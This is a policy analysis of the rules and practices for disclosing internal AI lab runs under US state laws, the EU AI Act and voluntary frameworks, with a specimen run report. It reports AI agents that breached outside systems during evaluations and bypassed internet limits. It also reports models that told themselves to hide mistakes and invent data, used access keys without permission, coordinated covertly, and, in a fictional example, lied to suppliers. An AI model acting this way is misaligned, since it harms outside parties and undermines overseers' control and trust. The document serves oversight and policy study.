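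The auditor checks whether the lab has followed the rules on its safety policy, release reports and internal-use summaries, so someone outside the lab could compare a summary with the tests and records behind it. But the auditor does not have to examine any particular run, so a training environment could still go unnoticed. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a redacted copy with a short summary of the findings. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may know more about the lab than the agency that enforces the law.

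Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a way in which Illinois goes beyond California. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

### The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on companies whose models pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company takes on these duties when it places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for commercial distribution or use in the EU, even free of charge.

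At first sight, this excludes a model that only the lab's own staff can use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that it often does not. Apollo, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, reasons as follows:

1. The Act also covers companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use. An AI system is a model together with what it needs to operate, such as tools.
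2. The rules for general-purpose models mention only placing on the market. A lab could therefore argue that it may use a model internally without triggering them.
3. Recital 97, a passage that explains the Act's purpose, connects the two. When a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
4. An agent that writes code inside a lab is a model with tools and permissions. Using it for real work in the EU could therefore trigger the rules for models.

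Apollo says the question remains open. The European Commission's guidelines support part of its argument. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This suggests that use in other internal processes does not count. A lab could argue that no current product depends on an agent that tests research ideas, though the Commission could answer that the agent is helping to build the next product. The Commission says its guidelines are not legally binding but will guide its enforcement.

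The Act has two exceptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, which covers most evaluation and training. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Apollo reads the second exception narrowly, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. The exception would probably cover a model that a lab has deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour, but it would not cover an agent that speeds up the training of the lab's next commercial model.

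The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). PPC Land reported that Meta would not sign the code. Signatories must give two main documents to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission.

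The first is a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risks in the models it is developing, selling or using. A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The AI Office can therefore learn, before a model exists, that a lab expects it to be much more capable than its earlier ones.

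The other document is a Model Report, which BCLP, a law firm, says signatories must provide before they place a model on the market. Measure 7.1 of the Code, which sets out part of the report's contents, requires a description of how a model is used in developing other models. Of the duties described here, this one deals most directly with self-improvement. A lab that used an agent to debug the training of its successor would have to describe that use, though a general description could be enough. The Code has no similar requirement for using a model to make money.

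When the report is due depends on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market, which is disputed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that for models used only internally, regulators mainly receive the general framework, because the detailed report is tied to placing a model on the market. If Apollo's reading of Recital 97 is right, putting an internal system into service also places its model on the market, so the lab would owe the report before its own staff began using the agent for real work. The report could then be due months earlier, because labs may use a model internally for months before publishing its system card.

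Signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including major cybersecurity breaches. This definition is broader than the American one, under which a breach that injures nobody may not count. The AI Office must protect confidential information in the documents it receives, so the public may not see them.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those talks are not enough. No court has settled whether the AI Act applies to internal research, and because the Commission prefers talks, it may not bring the question to court soon.

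### How far these laws reach into a lab

All three American states require a lab's safety policy to explain how the lab reviews risks before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", but none has yet defined "extensively". The term might cover one agent running for a month, or only thousands of agents working on the company's main code. Each lab will usually be the first to decide what it means when writing its own policy.

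The separate duty to send summaries does not contain the word "extensively", so it can also cover limited internal use. But it applies to "any assessment", so a lab that has not assessed a particular run has nothing to summarise about it, unless its own policy required an assessment. A lab's promises in its policy therefore matter legally, because breaking one is a violation even if nothing goes wrong.

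Reporting is also difficult when a model changes continuously. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the example of a model that a lab assesses in January, then trains further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may have very different abilities, although the lab could judge each change too small to disclose. The paper describes the American reports as quarterly, but a lab in California may set another reasonable interval for itself. The EU's Code requires additional tests at points the company chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. It also requires an updated report when a model's abilities change materially, but the company judges when that has happened.

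Large labs in New York and Illinois must file a statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so regulators there will know which companies they are regulating. The statement doesn't list models, so regulators could still be unaware that a lab is using an unreleased one. California has no such register. In all three states, the summaries give the lab's conclusions and need not include test data. No outsider has a legal duty to check the summaries until the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

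### The federal position

The federal government has left most reporting requirements for AI labs to the states. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord does not fill this gap, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that kept a run secret might harm its reputation without breaking any law.

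The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would go further in some respects. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, which would show far more than a summary. However, the bill would enforce this duty by prohibiting deployment, which it defines as giving someone outside the company access. The prohibition would not affect a lab that never released a model. Officials would also have to know about the model before they could request these materials.

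A future federal standard could replace some of the state duties. California and New York let a lab satisfy their incident rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and independent audits. California's law also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Securities law requires a company that offers shares to the American public to describe the material risks of its business in a prospectus, which anyone can read. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A prospectus from OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore need to cover the risk that agents cause expensive accidents, but it would not have to list evaluations or training environments. If an agent trying to run a shop lied to every customer and lost $10,000, the loss would be too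 small to matter to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Runs A, B and C under each law

The three invented runs show how these rules would apply. Run A is an isolated test of speeding up training, Run B has an internal agent try to make a profit with real money, and Run C trains a model on a simulated business.

The table applies to a large developer that has signed the EU's Code and whose model is above the American computing threshold, once the duties in New York and Illinois have begun. The answers are for each run before the model is released.

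| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if an incident follows | Unclear | Only if an incident follows |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only if an incident follows | Unclear | Only if an incident follows |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Only if an incident follows | Unclear | Only if an incident follows |
| EU AI Act and Code | Only if an incident follows | Unclear | Only if an incident follows |
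| White House accord | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

No run has the answer "must be reported" under any of these regimes.

Under the American laws, the answers for Runs A and C depend on whether the lab is developing the model or using it. The states define catastrophic risk to include risks from development, but they ask for summaries only about internal use. Testing a checkpoint in isolation and training it in a simulation fit development better than use. The duty to report incidents isn't limited to internal use, so it would apply if the model in Run C deceived the lab's monitors in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

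It is less certain whether European rules would require labs to report these two runs. Article 2(8) would exclude both from the Act, because testing and training come before any deployment. But signatories of the Code agree to manage risks during development too, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* interprets their commitment on incidents as covering models that never reach the market. A lab that had not signed the Code could argue that it owed no report even after an incident.

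Run B under SB 53 is the hardest case. The lab is using the model for real business, so the run is almost certainly internal use, but it is uncertain whether the lab has to include it in the quarterly summary.

An agent's starting budget is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. If the agent starts with $1,000 and sells novelty goods, the lab might conclude that such a small business could never cause $1 billion in damage, and make no separate assessment. But an agent with internet access could try to make money by breaking into other companies' systems, and the possible damage would then depend on how good it was at hacking. A lab would have a much stronger reason to assess the run if it used a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking.

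The safety policy that the lab wrote could determine whether the state learns about Run B. If the lab promised an assessment before any agent receives real money, it has to do one and send the state a summary. If it promised only a general review of each internal model, it might report in the summary that agents have internet access and never mention the business. Both policies could comply with SB 53, which requires a lab to describe its approach to internal use but doesn't list the activities it must assess.

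For EU law to apply, Run B would also need a connection to the EU, such as staff there who use the agent or its output. The exception for scientific research would not cover the run, because its purpose is profit. The agent would deal with people outside the lab, and if this affected their rights in the EU, the lab would find it harder to call the run a purely internal process.

If the lab later releases the model, the state laws require it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The summary might include the speed-up from Run A if the lab used it to judge whether the model could escape control. It probably would not include the profits from Run C, because the laws require risk assessments, not a list of the model's training tasks.

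## What labs disclose by choice and after incidents

No law clearly requires a lab to report Run A, B or C, so outsiders depend mostly on what the lab chooses to publish. Labs describe their agents' work in system cards, risk reports, automation figures, research posts and incident reports.

### What each kind of publication would reveal

A system card would probably cover Run A, the isolated test of speeding up training, because labs use such results to assess a model's ability. It would be much less likely to mention Run C, the simulated business used for training, because system cards describe training in general terms. California's release reports don't have to include profit scores, so Anthropic discusses its Vending-Bench results by choice. The timing of system cards is a bigger weakness, because they appear only at release and a model that stays inside the company may never get one.

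Risk reports partly fill this gap because they also cover internal models. Run B, in which an internal agent trades with real money, would belong in such a report if the lab thought it changed the risks. But a lab uses a risk report to argue for a conclusion about risk, and mentions individual runs only as evidence. The public version can also leave out important facts, as METR found with Anthropic's report of August 2026.

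Automation figures, such as Anthropic's 26%, measure how much self-improvement work a lab's models do in total, but give no information about any individual run. Runs B and C would not affect Anthropic's figure, because running a business is not AI research.

Research posts give the most detail about single runs. Project Vend closely resembles Run B, and Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty environments shows that a lab can describe a training run without revealing its code. The lab decides which runs to write about and when. Labs do publish unflattering results, as Anthropic did when its shop lost money, but readers can't tell how many similar runs went unpublished.

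OpenAI also publishes documents about its procedures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that risk assessment may take place at any stage of a model's life, including development. Its *Preparedness Framework* says that a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees that policy and recommends safeguards. The company answered similar questions in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025), part of a voluntary international scheme. These documents show who would assess a run like Run B, but not whether such a run has taken place.

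Incident reports can describe individual training runs, including the task and what the model did, but they cover only runs in which something went wrong and someone noticed.

### How five companies compare

OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about these tasks than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its coding agent, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The table lists known examples, and the companies may have published others.

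| | Published with a model | Published at other times | Incidents made public in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Self-improvement tests in system cards | "Research intern" announcement, benchmarks with priced tasks | Several, some only after outsiders reported them, and a written reporting framework |
| Anthropic | AI research tests and Vending-Bench results in system cards | Risk reports, R&D Automation Index, Project Vend | Four hacking incidents |
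| Google DeepMind | Vending-Bench 2 score for Gemini 3 Pro | AlphaEvolve's effect on training time | Three break-ins, confirmed after a newspaper report |
| Meta | None known | None known | One case, during tests by an outside company |
| xAI | Vending-Bench score for Grok 4 | None known | None known |

A company with few entries may run as many of these tasks as one with many. Publishing more also exposes a lab to more criticism. METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private one only because Anthropic had written both and given METR access.

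### OpenAI's framework for reporting incidents

OpenAI wrote its rules for reporting incidents after outsiders found an incident it had not disclosed. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed its agents' activity there and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

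OpenAI officials had known about the episode. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports the company's explanation that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described publicly. By that reasoning, a lab could choose not to disclose any unauthorised activity that involved no security breach and resembled behaviour already made public.

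OpenAI published the new rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Misalignment here means that a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

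Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to publish it, and an employee who disagrees with their decision can appeal to senior leadership. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain, each case goes on one of three tracks:

- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days.
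- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI publishes it within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slowest disclosure track. The most serious incidents are therefore likely to take the longest to reach the public. One reason to delay is that publishing the details of a security hole before its owner has closed it could help other attackers.

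Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, propose seven design dimensions, including the policy goal and who submits the reports. OpenAI's stated goal is to give outsiders evidence about the risks of its models. But OpenAI finds the incidents, decides how serious they are and writes the reports, so outsiders receive only the evidence it selects. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

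The framework would probably cover a case like Alibaba's ROME agent, which mined cryptocurrency during training, because nobody had authorised the mining. It is less clear how it would apply if the model in Run C lied to an imaginary supplier. Staff might call this misalignment, or they might say the model did what its score rewarded. If nothing unexpected happened in Run A, B or C, OpenAI would have nothing to report under the framework, however important the task was.

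### The six cases

OpenAI published six reports along with the framework. All six concern training or evaluation:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- While GPT-5.6 Sol was in training, models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. They often followed the instructions to hide mistakes.
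- A model that was looking up earnings figures for a California county used an access key without permission. When it couldn't find the figures, it made some up.
- On two occasions, in October 2025 and January 2026, models put files on the public internet in order to cite them or search with them.
- Models in separate training samples used one of OpenAI's internal software stores to exchange requests and answers.
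- In April 2026, agents working together on a spreadsheet uploaded it to the public internet, although their instructions were to use only local files.

The tasks in these reports are mostly everyday research and office work, and none is clearly a self-improvement or money-making task. But the reports describe individual training and evaluation tasks in more detail than system cards usually do. They disclose, for example, that OpenAI asked a model to list lakes larger than five square kilometres.

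CNA reports that OpenAI described the six cases as a first set, not a full account of the incidents it knew about. OpenAI also warned that the cases don't show how often its models misbehave or how serious the misbehaviour can be.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered several of the cases. OpenAI found the altered summaries on 9 August, 38 days before publication on 16 September. It found the instructions to hide mistakes on 9 July, 69 days before publication, and the unauthorised use of an access key on 25 May, 114 days before publication. The shortest delay was 27 business days, more than twice the 12 that the framework now allows for a minor investigation.

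The new deadlines can't help with incidents that nobody notices. OpenAI discovered the upload in the task about lakes on 25 May. If that was one of the two uploads from October and January, at least 114 days passed before the company found it.

### Four incidents and how long disclosure took

Four larger incidents in 2026 involved organisations outside the labs. In the table, the delay is the time from the event to the first known date the lab told the public or someone affected. The delay is given as a range where only the month is known.

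| | Kind of run | When it happened | When the lab learned of it | When the lab told others | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Cyber evaluation | 11–13 July | 20 July | The public by 23 July | At most 12 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Internal evaluation with a research task | 18 June | By 12 August | The Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Cyber evaluations | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
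| Three companies (Google) | Cyber evaluation | May | By late July | The public on 18 September, the companies on an unknown date | 110–140 days |

Disclosure was fastest in the Hugging Face case, but the victim made the breach public first. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage, Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent after that, so the short delay is weak evidence of how quickly it would report a breach that nobody else had noticed.

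An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal, which publishes statistics on the country's public health insurance. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that this happened during an internal evaluation, and that OpenAI and the government found no evidence of access to patient data.

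Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the breach to 18 June, 84 days before OpenAI's email of 10 September. It was already 19 June in Australia, so the delay is 83 days if the email's date is also Australian.

Late detection and late reporting both contributed to the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took at most 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the government. A rule requiring notice within days of discovery would have shortened only the second period.

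The government then took two weeks to tell the public. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the security hole on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and criticised OpenAI's delay. He also said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

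Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It is unclear when Anthropic first learned of the breaches. The security company Irregular provided some of Anthropic's tests, as it did for Google, Meta and OpenAI. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected labs about the problem in late July.

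Google received the same warning but said nothing publicly for another seven or eight weeks. It confirmed the incident on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that a Google executive told Reuters that Google had made sure the three affected companies knew about the incident, but she did not say when.

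Google argued that it didn't need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped by itself in each case. OpenAI's framework doesn't require harm for an incident to be reportable, so a similar incident at OpenAI might have qualified. Labs have no common standard, so whether the public hears about an incident can depend on which company's model was involved.

These incidents also revealed runs and models that the public might otherwise never have heard of. OpenAI disclosed in its account of the Hugging Face breach that an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. A system card would not normally mention a routine test question about Australian health spending, either. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the runs that outsiders can describe are a tiny fraction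 of the total.

Most of the evidence comes from cyber tests, and Irregular's testing problem affected several labs at once, so the four incidents are not independent examples. Agents in these tests are also more likely than most to break into a stranger's computer, and the stranger may notice. A simulated shop has no outside victims to report a problem. The incidents therefore show how slowly labs can discover and disclose accidents, but they aren't evidence that labs are hiding profit or self-improvement runs.

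### Pauses in training

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused some of their reinforcement learning. These announcements are unusual because they cover whole classes of training runs, including runs where nothing had gone wrong.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for stronger safeguards in training: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. According to the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told him that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also kept a larger run for a future model on hold until 28 August, according to its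 *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and covered "higher-risk" training environments. The company described it in the 31 August account of its security efforts, discussed earlier, and said it had also halted cyber evaluations by outside companies.

In September, OpenAI announced a second, broader pause covering all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with other uses in which they worked with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces the decision to an agent that got around its internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

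None of the announcements identifies the tasks that stopped. "Deployment-focused" training could include debugging AI experiments or running a simulated shop, since customers might want a model that can do either. Anthropic's "higher-risk" environments may have been mainly those with hacking tasks or internet access, so a closed business simulation like Run C could have continued throughout the pause. Anthropic must have sorted its environments by risk somehow to decide which to pause, so it probably has a more detailed list than it has made public.

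## What a report of a run would contain

No lab is known to publish a standard report on individual runs, so a format for one has to start from proposals about internal use in general. Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, which lists 15 items in four categories.

| Category | What the lab would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones and where they are stronger, their scores on a few tests of AI research, and their share of the computing the lab spends on running models internally |
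| Usage | The kinds of task, how long the models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards, how the lab has tried to break them, and scores on tests of misalignment |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, rules for staff, which behaviours the lab watches for and how it would respond, and how it reviews its practices |

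If a lab finds all this too much, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours it watches for, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that an expert reviews. They prefer a separate document to a section in a system card, because much internal use is unrelated to a release. The lab would update it every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the contents.

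Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and with what effects. One of their main concerns is the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. A lab could estimate it by taking random samples of its agents' work and recording the defects, their severity and whether human reviewers had missed them. Other measures need only existing records, such as a list of what agents may do without approval, or the share of research spending that goes to computing:

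$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs for research}}{\text{total research spending}} \times 100$$

A lab that spends $8 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 80%. If it spends $18 billion of $20 billion the next year, the share rises to 90%. Agents may have taken over researchers' work, or the lab may just have paid for a larger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several measures together. Even then, if choosing the research direction were the last task left to people, handing it to AI might speed up progress enormously but barely change the figures.

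*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures of this kind. Neither company has proposed a value at which it would limit its work.

### What these proposals leave out

Both lists describe a lab's models, staff or spending as a whole. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had lasted, but gave these questions lower priority. A lab could therefore answer all 15 of their questions without mentioning Run B, in which an agent trades with real money.

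*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* might not cover Run B either. It calls for an updated report within 14 days if a riskier internal system, or a serious incident, undermines the lab's argument that internal use is safe. But it treats adding a single tool as a minor change, and access to a bank account could count as a single tool.

A report on one run would need six more items:

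- **The goal**, with the exact instruction and the way the lab scored the result. An agent told that only its bank balance counts may behave differently from one told to obey the law.
- **The effect on the model**, meaning whether the score or the records of the run changed any model's weights.
- **Real-world access**, including money, the internet and contact with people. The lab should give both the access it intended and the access that its logs show.
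- **The longest time without human input.** An average could hide a weekend when nobody was watching.
- **The stopping rule**, such as a date, a spending limit or a maximum loss.
- **Unexpected conduct.** *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a deliberately low bar here, so that labs report warning signs as well as confirmed misbehaviour. For attempts to subvert research, Chan and colleagues would record the action, its date and context, how the lab detected it, its severity, and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood. The same details would suit a business run.

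### A specimen report for Run B

The report below describes a fictional run, and every figure in it is invented. The last column shows who would receive each line. Publication means disclosure to everyone, reporting means disclosure to a regulator, and outside review means access for someone who has agreed to keep the details confidential.

| Line | Entry | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Internal use, to see whether an agent can run a small online shop | Publication |
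| Goal and score | "Make as much profit as you can within the law." Score: final bank balance | Publication |
| Dates | 1–19 March | Publication |
| Model | Unreleased. Better at negotiating than the lab's public models, no better at hacking | Reporting |
| Effect on models | None. The lab will not train on the records | Publication |
| Money | $5,000. Payments above $500 need an employee's approval | Publication |
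| Other access | Web browser, email, one shop account, one bank account. No access to the lab's code | Reporting |
| Longest time without human input | 31 hours | Publication |
| Safeguards | An automatic monitor on every action and a daily check by an employee | Outside review |
| Stopping rule | 28 days, a balance below $2,000 or an employee's order. An employee stopped the run on day 19 | Publication |
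| Result | Profit of $640, before $1,900 in computing costs | Publication |
| Unexpected conduct | Day 9: told two suppliers about a rival offer that did not exist. Day 19: opened a second payment account without permission. An employee noticed six hours later | Publication, without names |
| People affected | Two suppliers and 212 customers. The lab informed both suppliers and repaid the discounts | Reporting |
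| Full log | 41,000 actions, with all messages and the model's written reasoning | Outside review |

Some lines help to check others. The 31 hours without human input, for example, mean that at least one daily check came late.

### Who should receive each line

Most of the report can be public, because it shows what the lab risked without revealing how it builds its models. The purpose, goal and dates let readers identify the run and compare it with others. The entries on money and effects on models let them judge how much was at stake and whether the run could still matter after it ended. The unsupervised time and the stopping rule show how closely the lab watched the run. Publishing the result with its costs would prevent the lab from advertising a $640 profit on a run that lost money overall. People who deal with such agents also have reason to know about invented offers and unauthorised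 accounts. The lab should publish only after the run ends, since strangers might otherwise try to cheat the agent.

The line on the model should go to a regulator, because it could reveal an unreleased product to competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing such information after a short delay. A list of the agent's accounts would help anyone who wanted to trick it, and the details of suppliers and customers are private, but a regulator could use them to check that the lab had informed the people affected.

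Safeguards need outside review because a detailed description could help people, or other models, evade them. The full log contains private messages and is too long for most regulators to read, but a reviewer with access to it could check whether the second payment account was the only extra one. The reviewer could also use a method that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research. Auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from an AI, and if they can't, work on it stops until they can.

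Outside reviewers don't always get this much access. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. A similar review of a report on Run B could find contradictions in the report but not facts the lab had left out. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

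### What would change for Runs A and C

Run A is an isolated test of faster training, so the report would list its purpose as evaluation and enter "none" for money and affected people. The goal should also identify the starting program, because nobody can interpret the speed-up without it. The effect on models would be "none" at first, but the lab would have to amend the report if an engineer later adopted the code. The lab could publish the speed-up but should show the code only to an outside reviewer, since it may contain trade secrets.

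Run C trains a model on a simulated business. The entry for its effect on models would be "yes", followed by the name of any released model that inherits the training. The money is simulated, and nobody outside the lab is affected during the run. A single report would have to cover every training session, possibly many thousands, so it would give unexpected conduct as a rate. An entry such as "lied to suppliers in 2% of sessions at the start of training and 25% at the end" would be much more worrying than one invented offer in Run B, because the model could carry the habit into other work. The lab should publish that it trained a model on profit, but give the exact reward, including any penalties for lying, only to the regulator, because competitors could copy it.

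### Why labs can't report every run

About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to the company's figures in Mint. If agents work around the clock and each run lasts *h* hours, the number of runs a day is

$$R = 30{,}000 \times \frac{24}{h}$$

With eight-hour runs, this gives 90,000 runs a day, or about 33 million a year. If a regulator spent ten minutes on each report, it would need 1,875 people reading eight hours every day for this one platform.

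Eight hours is probably far too long for an average run. Anthropic's monitoring flags 100,000 transcripts each week. Business Today reports that these are one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. If all those transcripts came from these 30,000 agents, the average transcript would cover three to six minutes of work. There may be fewer runs than transcripts, because one agent can start many helpers, each with its own transcript.

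Labs could reduce the number of reports by reporting on whole pieces of work. Bodkin and colleagues use the term "contribution" for a unit of research defined by its purpose and effect, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method. One contribution may involve hundreds of agents running at the same time. There would still be far too many contributions to report individually, so a rule would need a threshold. Counting contributions instead of runs would also stop a lab from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large job into small runs.

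### Which runs deserve their own report

| Threshold | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Large training experiments | Run B, and Run A if the small model is cheap to train |
| Hours without supervision | Run B, if the limit is below 31 hours | Short runs that do harm quickly, and most sessions of Run C |
| Real-world access | Run B | Runs A and C, and access the lab did not intend |
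| Effect on a successor model | Run C, and Run A if the lab adopts the code | Run B |

A threshold based on computing use is the easiest to measure, but it works poorly for money-making tasks. A run of Vending-Bench 2 can cost less than $1,000, and the research task that led to OpenAI's Medicare breach probably needed little computing too.

Hours without supervision are harder to count. Anthropic found that its programming agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as in October 2025. These figures come from customers, and a lab's own agents may work for much longer. The Decoder notes that the increase was steady across model releases, so a fixed limit could apply to more and more runs even without a new model. A lab could also reset the count by having an employee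 click "continue" without reading anything.

Access to the real world is closely tied to harm, but labs don't always know what access an agent has. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that all four cyber evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet came from the same outside partner. A misconfiguration was the cause in at least three of them, so Anthropic would have marked those runs as having no access. A rule limited to a lab's own runs would also miss tests by contractors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 incident report about agents that attempted exploits on Epoch's website during a third party's alignment evaluation.

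A run can affect a successor long after it ends, for instance when a lab decides to train on old records. Taken literally, this threshold would also cover too many runs, because Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, and much of that code may contribute to the next model in some way. The rule would have to name particular effects, such as changes to a model's training code, training data or rewards.

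The best single rule would require a report if a run either has real-world access or affects a successor in one of these ways. It would cover Runs B and C, and Run A once the lab adopts the code. Access should mean spending money, contacting people or changing outside systems. It should not include reading web pages, because many research agents probably need to do that. A run planned only to read web pages would then be exempt even if its agent broke into a website, so serious unexpected conduct should require a report whatever access was planned. The level of detail required could depend on how much computing the run used and how many hours it ran unsupervised.

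### Reporting the rest in aggregate

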